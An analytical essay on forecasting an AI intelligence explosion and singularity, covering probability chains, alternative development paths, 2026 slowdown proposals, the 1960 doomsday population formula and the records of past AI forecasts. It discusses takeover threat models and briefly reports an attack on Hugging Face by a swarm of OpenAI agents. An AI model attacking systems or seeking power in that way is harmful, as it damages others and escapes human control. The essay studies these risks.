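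Here a common cause lowers the chance that at least one route succeeds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody builds a dangerous AI, which would close all ten routes, and that otherwise each route has a 20% chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 45%, compared with 65% if the routes were independent.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

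All these corrections leave the list of steps in place. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to do about the possibility that the argument as a whole is unsound. A calculation gives the probability of an outcome on the assumption that the reasoning behind it is correct, so the full probability is

P(outcome) = P(outcome if sound) × P(sound) + P(outcome if unsound) × P(unsound)

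In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic, since one statistical model suggests that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that top journals do.

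Long chains of reasoning are especially prone to error. A safety analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven took around 30 steps to conclude that the risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. The argument did have a flaw, which physicists missed for the collider's first five years. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. The corrected risk estimate was still tiny.

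Forecasts about AI are far less reliable than particle physics. The table applies the formula with two illustrative figures, a 20% chance that the argument is unsound and a 5% chance of the outcome if it is.

| Estimate from the argument | After the correction |
| --- | --- |
| 0.00002% (Thorstad, for catastrophe by 2070) | 1% |
| 12% (six steps at 70%) | 10.6% |
| 37% (six steps with a common cause) | 31% |
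| 96% (someone Sempere met, for catastrophe by 2070) | 78% |

The correction hardly changes moderate estimates but greatly changes very low or very high ones. Thorstad could fairly object that he has several separate reasons for his view, and Ord and colleagues agree that independent arguments help. If two independent arguments each have a 20% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is only 4%. Thorstad's corrected figure would then be 0.2%, which is still ten thousand times his original estimate.

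A forecaster has to use something other than the argument to estimate the probability that applies if the argument is unsound. If she has already lowered the probability of every step because she distrusts long arguments, she shouldn't also apply the full correction, because that would count the same doubt twice.

### Checks on a chain of steps

One quick check is to regroup the steps and estimate each group directly. Giving each of the six steps 70% implies a 34% chance that AI takes over AI research by the forecaster's chosen date (steps 1 to 3). If the forecaster would have said 50% when asked that single question, the estimates are inconsistent, and using 50% raises the total from 12% to 17%. Carlsmith's three-premise version was a check of this kind, though he doubts that it did much to remove bias, because he had got used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

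Another approach is to estimate the probability of the opposite outcome, as Carlsmith also did. He gave a 35% chance that power-seeking AI won't be feasible by 2070. If it is feasible, he gave a 65% chance that safe versions won't be much harder to build than unsafe ones. If they are much harder, he gave an 80% chance that AI still won't disempower people. Combined, these give about a 95% chance of a good outcome, which matches his 5% for catastrophe.

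For the six steps at 70%, the chain fails 88% of the time, and its failures divide up like this.

| Where the chain stops | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Step 1: capabilities stop rising at the present rate | 30% |
| Step 2: the gains don't carry over to the whole research job | 21% |
| Step 3: AI doesn't take over the research | 15% |
| Step 4: improvements don't keep coming sooner | 10% |
| Step 5: acceleration ends before superintelligence | 7% |
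| Step 6: superintelligence doesn't bring almost unlimited power | 5% |

Someone who expects superintelligence but doubts that it could do whatever it wanted will find the last figure far too low. They would have to lower step 6, raise some of the earlier steps, or both. Someone impressed by the pace of AI progress in 2026 may find the first figure too high, at least for a date two or three years away.

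It also helps to suppose that a step has failed and ask what else would lead to the same outcome. Five steps at 70% each give a 17% chance of an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence. But superintelligence may be possible without step 4. If steady progress has a 30% chance of producing it by the same date when the first three steps hold and step 4 fails, this adds 3 percentage points, raising the chance of superintelligence to 20%.

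## Allowing for other paths AI could take

If one of the six steps fails, AI will still develop, in a direction that depends largely on which step fails. Five paths cover most of the possibilities.

| Path | Cause | Step that fails | Early sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities level off | Money, electricity, data or ideas run short | 1 | Spending keeps rising while time horizons take longer to double |
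| Gains stay where answers are easy to check | Training works poorly when no program can score the attempts | 2 | Test scores rise much faster than the amount of real work AI completes |
| People slow development | Laws, agreements between companies or a crisis | Usually 3 | Companies delay training runs, and governments limit the use of AI to build AI |
| Progress stays fast and steady | Better AI only just makes up for harder research | 4 | AI does more and more of the research, but the pace stays the same |
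| A burst of acceleration ends | Experiments, chips or training time hold back everything else | 5 | The pace jumps, then settles at a new speed |

Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used for some of his own curves, has argued for levelling off longer than anyone else. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of arguments about the long-term future of technology, reports his view that anything growing under competition meets a natural limit and therefore follows an S-curve. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at about 72%. When Fisher and Severini wrote, it was about 92% in the United States and still rising. Some economists expect a slowdown because slow innovation in one industry holds back every industry that depends on it. Nothing measured in 2026 looks like the early sign of levelling off in the table, since time horizons are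 doubling faster than before. Levelling off is a more plausible forecast for 2040 than for 2028.

The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that AI's gains will stay where answers are easy to check. Where there is no clear measure of a good result, as in management, AI learns mostly by copying people, so he doesn't expect it to outperform them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom the economist Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter Noahpinion, thinks AI can still improve at AI research, because results in that field can be checked too. If Patel is right, gains could stay in checkable fields and still set off an intelligence explosion. In that case, the more telling sign would be whether AI learns to choose good research questions. METR made an early attempt to find out by testing whether models could design useful evaluations, and one model has nearly passed.

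Patel also expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work per week as a person. Today's AIs work at about ten times human speed, and a week has 168 hours instead of 40, which gives a factor of 42. However, if the stock of chips stays the same, Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 implies that 50 times the work would make research only about nine times as fast. That would be an enormous burst, but the speedup could stop there. Thorstad's bottleneck argument points to the same path, and Ord considers some kind of ceiling plausible. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas add that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last.

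### Fast progress without an explosion

Smith argued in November that people spend too much time debating whether an intelligence explosion will happen. He expects AI to become superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years, even at the current steady rate. In 2023 leading models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved a famous open problem in mathematics in 88 hours. Nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion, so he doubts that a real one would be more dangerous, or even easy to distinguish from current progress.

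He also thinks steady progress could have sudden effects. Businesses usually adopt a technology once it becomes good enough to pay for itself. Productivity then rises quickly in that line of work, and the gain is soon complete. Smith cites research that found this pattern in electrification and computer-controlled machines. An AI that improved smoothly could become good enough for one occupation after another, and the people in each would experience an abrupt change.

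His other argument is that people could do little about an explosion anyway. If it starts when AI reaches a certain level, halving the rate of progress would only postpone it, from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could arrange one.

The first argument is convincing about whether AI will surpass people, since that does not require step 4, but less convincing about how much time people would have to notice and correct a mistake. Smith himself accepts that slowing down might let safety research catch up if progress is steady, but says an explosion would leave it behind immediately. So the two paths do call for different policies.

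The claim about halting assumes that an explosion starts at a fixed level, but in the standard model that level also depends on how companies use their AI. Li and colleagues found that growth becomes merely exponential if companies move enough of their AI workforce to safety research as capability rises. A rule about the self-improvement loop could therefore prevent an explosion without stopping AI progress, if someone could enforce it.

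### Whether a singularity is inevitable

Bostrom once wrote that a "posthuman" future requires present trends to continue and superintelligence to be possible, and that neither is guaranteed. Fisher and Severini call this the weak form of the belief that AI will transform society. The strong form holds that the transformation is certain, and people have defended it in two main ways.

Kurzweil defends the extrapolation with his law of accelerating returns, in which a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. He traces the pattern back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and has called the singularity humanity's "destiny".

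In 1904 the historian Henry Adams saw that coal extraction kept doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration like Kurzweil's, which he later extended to thought itself. He wrongly predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams's failure doesn't refute Kurzweil, whose record for computers is much better documented, but both of them treated a pattern in past technologies as a force that produces new ones. Transistors succeeded vacuum tubes because engineers found a replacement and companies paid for it, and no law guarantees that this will happen the next time. Fisher and Severini make a similar criticism of Modis's S-curves, so the objection applies equally to a law of levelling off.

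Vinge's argument from competition is better, because it does explain why people would keep going. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote in 1993. He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner such a large economic or military advantage that any country forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought this would be true even if every government were terrified of the result.

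This leaves out that fear of losing control over AI can give a country reason to stop racing. Suppose a country values winning the race at 100 and losing control at minus 1,000. If racing adds 5 percentage points to the chance of losing control, the expected loss is 50, and racing is worthwhile. If it adds 15 points, the expected loss is 150, and the country should stop. The calculation changes if a rival will race regardless, because stopping alone then removes less of the danger.

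*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a fuller model of a two-player race, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In its four possible outcomes, both players pause, both race, both prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. Vinge's argument describes the outcomes in which somebody races, but whether they occur depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the players value winning, how much they fear losing control and whether they believe the prize exists.

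Belief in inevitability affects those quantities. Fisher and Severini argue that people who think powerful AI is certain feel strong pressure to build it first, so if it ever does become inevitable, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. The political scientist Dave Karpf also writes, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. Technology develops where there is money to be made, and regulation changes which technologies make money.

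### Technologies that people held back

History supports neither Vinge nor the view that governments can stop whatever they fear.

Nuclear weapons are the most important mixed case. States that had the means to build them and wanted them badly enough were hard to stop, and nine countries now have them. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries would have them by the 1970s. That year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they could not reliably detect them from a distance. The later SALT agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count.

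Agreements did worse when cheating was invisible. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. By contrast, after scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries banned the cloning of people, and nobody has produced a verified cloned baby. These bans had few determined opponents because little money or military power was at stake.

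AI resembles the hard cases because the rewards are enormous and because, as The New Indian Express points out, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. But AI also resembles nuclear weapons in a helpful way, since the largest training runs need vast amounts of electricity and chips that only a few factories can make. Governments could watch those inputs more easily than they could watch a biology laboratory, although they are an imperfect measure when software keeps getting more efficient.

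In most of these cases, restraint delayed or limited a technology without abolishing it. But a ten-year delay can matter as much as a ban for a forecast that gives a date.

### The attempt to slow AI in 2026

This path now has supporters inside the companies. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, though not to slow down now, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

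On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for pacing AI development. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He also cited the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

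Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside each company with the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Sam Altman also promised to admit evaluators, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

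Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold China back. Trump told the United Nations on September 22, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, though he was using the word as a new name for AI in general. A week later he and six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety policies and audits, which he described as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In a speech to Asia-Pacific leaders on November 19, he opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Hindustan Times' *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be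 stifled'*. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as saying "globalist" instead of "robust", which would be a narrower objection.

The day after Trump's speech to the United Nations, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. This definition requires far less than Good's, so the law would also stop AI that passed human ability through steady progress, without an intelligence explosion. Prosecutors might argue that some current models already qualify. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils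 bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

Companies have already accepted short delays. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Even if every company paused for six weeks each year, each would lose little more than a tenth of a year's work.

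Another proposal could do more. On November 30 Amodei suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such a rule would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. If each round doubled the efficiency of AI software, a thousandfold gain would take ten rounds, and the waiting alone would last 20 to 30 months. For a millionfold gain, it would last 39 to 59 months. In the standard model with *r* at 1.39, the same gains take 15.5 and 16.6 months. The wait would turn an accelerating loop into a steady one, though companies could partly get around it by making each round bigger.

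The rule is still only a proposal, and foreign companies would not have to obey it. Checking compliance would also require people inside the companies, and Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators are not getting the full access the companies promised.

Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz wants him to separate feasibility from desirability by saying whether he would support a pause that included everyone who mattered. The distinction also matters for forecasts, because a prediction that nobody will stop AI is weaker evidence when it comes from people who don't want it stopped.

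Evidence from 2026 makes a complete halt in the next two or three years unlikely, but further short delays very likely. A disaster could change that quickly. Two-thirds of Americans already think AI is moving too fast, according to Rodriguez, and Amodei was responding partly to an incident that hurt nobody.

### Scenarios and predictions

People often present paths like these as scenarios rather than predictions. Forecasters give outcomes probabilities, which anyone can later compare with what happened. A scenario describes one way events could unfold, in enough detail for planners to work out what a decision would lead to in that case. The oil company Shell made the method famous in the early 1970s. Its planners worked through a future in which producing countries restricted supply, so its managers had already considered that possibility when oil prices soared in 1973.

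Detail therefore makes a scenario more useful, even though it makes a prediction less probable. The dated events in *AI 2027* show readers what a government would have to do in a given month. The AI Futures Project has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is a proposal for international action rather than a forecast of how governments will act.

Some decisions hardly depend on which path AI takes. In August, Fist and Khan, researchers at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended "low-regret" policies, which have little downside if the dangers turn out to be exaggerated. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they wanted the government to prepare for a slowdown without starting one. Embedded evaluators, for example, would be useful whether progress stayed steady, accelerated or slowed because a law required it, and would waste only a little money if capabilities levelled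 off.

Other decisions require probabilities. A company that borrows heavily to build data centres may go bankrupt if capabilities level off, so its directors have to estimate how likely that is.

### Dividing 100% among the paths

To turn the paths into a forecast, a reader has to choose a date and assign every possible future to exactly one path. Suppose the date is the end of 2035, and "singularity" means an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence (steps 1 to 5). Slow adoption could still keep a superintelligence from gaining much power, but that belongs to step 6. If a future fits two paths, for example because a law slows AI just as chips run short, it belongs to the path whose cause came first.

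The first column of figures shows an illustrative starting estimate. In the second, the reader has become more confident in the singularity for some general reason and raised it from 10% to 25%. The other five paths must now share 75% instead of 90%, so each keeps five-sixths of its old value. People often forget to lower the other paths, which in this example would make the estimates add up to 115%.

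| Path by the end of 2035 | Starting estimate | Singularity raised to 25% | After AI takes over one company's research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities level off | 10% | 8% | 2.5% |
| Gains stay where answers are easy to check | 20% | 17% | 5% |
| People slow development | 20% | 17% | 5% |
| Progress stays fast and steady | 30% | 25% | 37.5% |
| A burst of acceleration ends | 10% | 8% | 25% |
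| Singularity | 10% | 25% | 25% |

The last column goes back to the first estimate and updates it on a specific piece of news, that AI has taken over all the research at a leading company. Suppose that, out of 100 futures, this happens in 1 of the 10 where capabilities level off, 2 of the 20 where gains stay in checkable fields, 2 of the 20 where people slow development, 15 of the 30 steady futures, and all 20 with a burst or a singularity. That makes 40 futures, and dividing each path's count by 40 gives the new estimates.

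The singularity is at 25% in both columns, but the rest of the forecast is very different. The news has raised the probability of a temporary burst as much as that of a singularity, because the two look the same at first. It has also made steady progress more likely, so counting the news as evidence for the singularity alone would go too far. To tell a singularity from a burst, a reader would need to see improvements still speeding up after limits on chips and experiments should have begun to slow them.

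The probability of a singularity depends on the combined probability of the alternatives, not on how many there are, so listing five other paths in a table doesn't mean the odds are five to one against it. A racehorse with five rivals has a 60% chance of winning if each rival has an 8% chance. Splitting levelling off into separate paths for money, electricity, data and ideas would lengthen the table to nine rows without changing the probability of a singularity.

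Because AI could take other paths, the singularity isn't certain, which is what Karpf set out to show, as did Fisher and Severini. But the existence of other paths doesn't settle how likely it is. According to The Journal (2026), Anthropic wrote in June that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable" but could arrive sooner than most governments are ready for. Both can be true, since even an outcome with a 90% chance isn't inevitable.

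## Checking the result against past forecasts

A forecaster who has estimated a probability for the whole chain can check it against how earlier predictions turned out, since that record doesn't depend on her estimates for the six steps. Every prediction of a singularity whose date has arrived has been wrong, which suggests lowering the probability, but forecasts of what AI would be able to do within a year or two have mostly been too cautious, which suggests raising it.

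### The singularity due on November 13, 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* that dated doomsday to Friday, November 13, 2026. They had gathered 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years, as Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts, and fitted a hyperbola to them:

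population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The formula divides by zero in November 2026, and its exponent is so close to 1 that the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. In 1960, 67 years remained, so the next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after that 17, and the one after that 8.

Von Foerster expected this because people cooperate. Fruit flies in a jar crowd each other until their numbers level off, but more people can produce better technology, which supports still more people. Li and colleagues point out that the same kind of equation is now a hypothesis about software. The growth rate rises with population to the power 1.01 in the population version, and with software quality to the power 0.39 in the AI version with *r* at 1.39.

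The exact day was partly a joke, since November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). The fit had a margin of about five and a half years either way. That margin was too narrow, since *End of the world in 2026* shows that a slightly different exponent and a doomsday around 2100 also match the data reasonably well.

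For a long time the formula did better than its critics expected. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) reports that demographers called it "ridiculous", and that one of them, Harold Dorn, wrote two years later that it would be proved unreliable in record time. But the economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Nautilus, found that it consistently beat conventional projections in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The table compares the formula's dates for population milestones with the actual dates given by Popular Science.

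| Year | Population from the formula | Real population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1800 | 0.8 billion | 1 billion |
| 1927 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 2022 | 37 billion | 8 billion |

The real population fell behind the formula around 1993, halfway to the predicted date, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The cause was already present when the paper came out. The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that the population had boomed because better nutrition, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive. But death rates can only fall so far, and families have fewer children once most of them survive.

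Population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today* (2026) reports. The formula predicted only about 1.6% for that year and didn't reach 2.3% until 1984. Growth had run so far ahead of the formula that the population stayed above the predicted curve until 1993, even though the growth rate was falling. Someone who checked only the number of people would have seen nothing wrong until then, although the turn was visible in the growth rate in the 1960s. Similarly, in step 4, AI could stay well above an old trend line for years after its doubling times had stopped shrinking.

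Early critics also objected that the population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This is a minimum generation time of the kind Ord describes, and it does rule out an infinite population. But the formula's doubling time doesn't fall to nine months until 2025, when it predicts 120 billion people on Earth, so the forecast would still have been wildly wrong with this limit included. Growth fell below the formula's predictions long before the limit mattered, because people chose to have smaller families.

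An AI loop would not depend on that choice, since a company that grows richer has no obvious reason to run fewer AI researchers. So the population case is weak evidence that the AI loop would break in the same way. It is better evidence for Birchenall's point that von Foerster assumed the conditions of his own era were permanent. Birchenall writes that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the growth of the farming era would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

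### Other dated predictions

Two forecasts made in 1965 turned out to be wrong. Irving John Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do any work a man can do.

In 1993, Vinge expected people to have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023, and said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. The first prediction was too early, and the second still has four years to run. Kurzweil's dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity are also still in the future. After the past three years of AI progress, 2029 looks much less eccentric than it did when he chose it, but it is too soon to count it as a success.

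In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the mid-twentieth century. More than a third put it about 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made, and experts' dates were much like everyone else's. A date about twenty years away is near enough to interest people and far enough off that the forecaster may have retired before anyone checks. People would probably make such a prediction today even if human-level AI were not twenty years away, though the prediction could still be right.

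Company leaders have recently made forecasts with shorter deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), an anonymous tracker of public predictions about AI, had judged five of its eleven predictions by September and counted four as misses. One miss was Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Because the tracker includes only the loudest predictions, its 20% success rate cannot be generalized to all AI forecasts.

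Another of the four misses was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation from June. Hinton said that cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, so they still needed radiologists. He had also based his picture of the profession on one former student, who disliked talking to people and only read scans. Hinton says AI is now replacing that part of the work, but he misjudged how much of the job it made up. A forecaster who goes straight from step 1 to step 3 could make the same mistake.

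### Near-term forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts of test scores and revenue show the opposite pattern. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and only company leaders had been too optimistic. Todd thinks that reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

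| Question | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
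| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress than most, but his forecast that FrontierMath would reach 97% in 2030 was still more than three years too late. He gives two reasons for his early mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% as the natural continuation of a rise from 2% to 4%, but steady growth on a logarithmic scale would take the score from 10% to 20%.

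He and most other forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment by now. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of this year may turn out too high.

Not all forecasters underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people, most of whom work on AI or have studied it, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about RE-Bench, METR's test of open-ended machine-learning problems, but too high on one programming test and too low on cybersecurity and computer use. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology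 as the country's most important problem, about three times the real share.

*AI 2027*, the fastest well-known forecast, has been too fast. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's own writers, found that its measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July. At that pace, a year of the scenario takes 16 months. Its revenue forecast, however, was too low. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year. Overall, progress has been faster than nearly all the expert panels predicted, but slower than in a scenario that many people dismissed as absurd.

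An older, more technical forecast also appears to have been too slow. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra compared the computing power that AI companies could afford with rough estimates of what human-level AI would need, and arrived at a date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* credits Cotra with getting most of the surprising premises right, above all that progress would come from ever more computing power, but concludes that the date is now about twenty years too late. That conclusion is provisional, since nobody has built such an AI.

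### The 2022 tournament

The best controlled evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers.

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress. Four of the questions were about three tests of language models and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems won in July 2025. The superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad gold medal, the probabilities were 2.3% and 8.6%.

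On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected, so a fair figure for how much the results favour the experts is much closer to the ratio for a single question than to the product of all four, which is about 65 to 1. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

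The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they expected too much progress. They predicted that hydrogen from renewable electricity would cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about a thirtieth of what the superforecasters had predicted and a sixtieth of what the experts had. Those technologies need factories, customers and cheap energy, much as an AI would if it had to turn intelligence into power over the physical world.

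The institute also compared people with two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. Combining everyone's forecasts helped a great deal, but the combined forecasts still did not beat the extended trend. This supports extrapolation over two or three years, as do the records of solar installations and birth rates. But von Foerster's formula also extended a trend, and it worked for 33 years before it failed.

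### How far ahead people can see

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and found that their accuracy fell towards chance at around five years ahead. Skill extends the range somewhat, though the improvement measured in one study still covers less than a year. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would and wouldn't happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

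Some subjects stay predictable for longer. Tetlock and colleagues later scored judgements people made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Both subjects change slowly, and in most years not at all. This makes them easier to forecast than a singularity, which a forecaster who assumes no change would miss.

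Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, given the population data of his day, could have dated doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. For Charlemagne and Elizabeth, the error is about a quarter of the time that was left. Li and colleagues similarly prove that, in their random model of self-improvement, the uncertainty about the date never shrinks as a share of the time remaining. If each improvement is a doubling, nine-tenths of outcomes fall between about half and 1.7 times the average wait, so an average wait of two months gives a range of about one month to more than three.

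Both results assume that the equation is right. Forecasts made with it in the times of Charlemagne, Elizabeth and Napoleon would have given fairly similar dates, even though the predicted event was not going to happen.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to show how often something happens. The hard part is deciding which past cases AI resembles, because each choice gives a different estimate.

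People who doubt the singularity often compare it to failed predictions of apocalypse. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists nuclear war, pollution and resource exhaustion, overpopulation, and global warming as technological disasters that many people expected to destroy civilisation, though civilisation has survived so far. It traces such popular fears to the years after the First World War, when people correctly reasoned that weapons would keep getting more destructive.

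Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough way to turn such a list into a probability. If something has not happened in any of *n* cases, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). Four failures give 17%, and a hundred give 1%. The list easily reaches a hundred if it includes every sect that set a date for the end of the world.

This class also has faults that adding more predictions wouldn't fix. A nuclear war could still happen, so that prediction has not failed in the way a dated one has. Warnings may also have prevented some of the disasters. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that researchers debated this possibility in Vienna at a conference marking von Foerster's date. Finally, a correct prediction of human extinction could never be added to the list, because nobody would be left to add it. This last fault matters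 less for a singularity that people survive.

Those who regard AI as a normal technology compare it with steam power, electricity and computers, which economists call general-purpose technologies because they change most industries. Economists list about two dozen of these. Each took decades to spread and none set off an explosion, so Laplace's rule gives about a 4% chance that the next one will. But step 3 is the claim that AI will differ from the rest of the class by doing research into better versions of itself. Once a forecaster assumes that step 3 has happened, the class is weak evidence about steps 4 and 5, though it is much better evidence about how slowly step 6 might go.

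A third choice is past jumps in the growth of the world economy. There have been two, when people took up farming about 12,000 years ago and when they industrialised. Two jumps in 12,000 years make the chance of one in any given decade about 1 in 600. The economist Robin Hanson instead measures the eras by how many times the economy doubled. He estimates that the farming economy doubled about every 900 years, so roughly a dozen doublings separated the two jumps. Today's economy doubles in about 20 years, so a decade contains half a doubling. Counted in doublings, the same two events give a chance of about 1 in 24 per decade, 25 times as high.

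A reference class gives a forecaster a starting point, which she then adjusts for evidence specific to AI. For example, she might think the evidence of 2026, such as METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, is ten times as likely if the world is heading for a singularity as if it isn't. The factor of ten is illustrative, and the reference classes don't all concern quite the same event.

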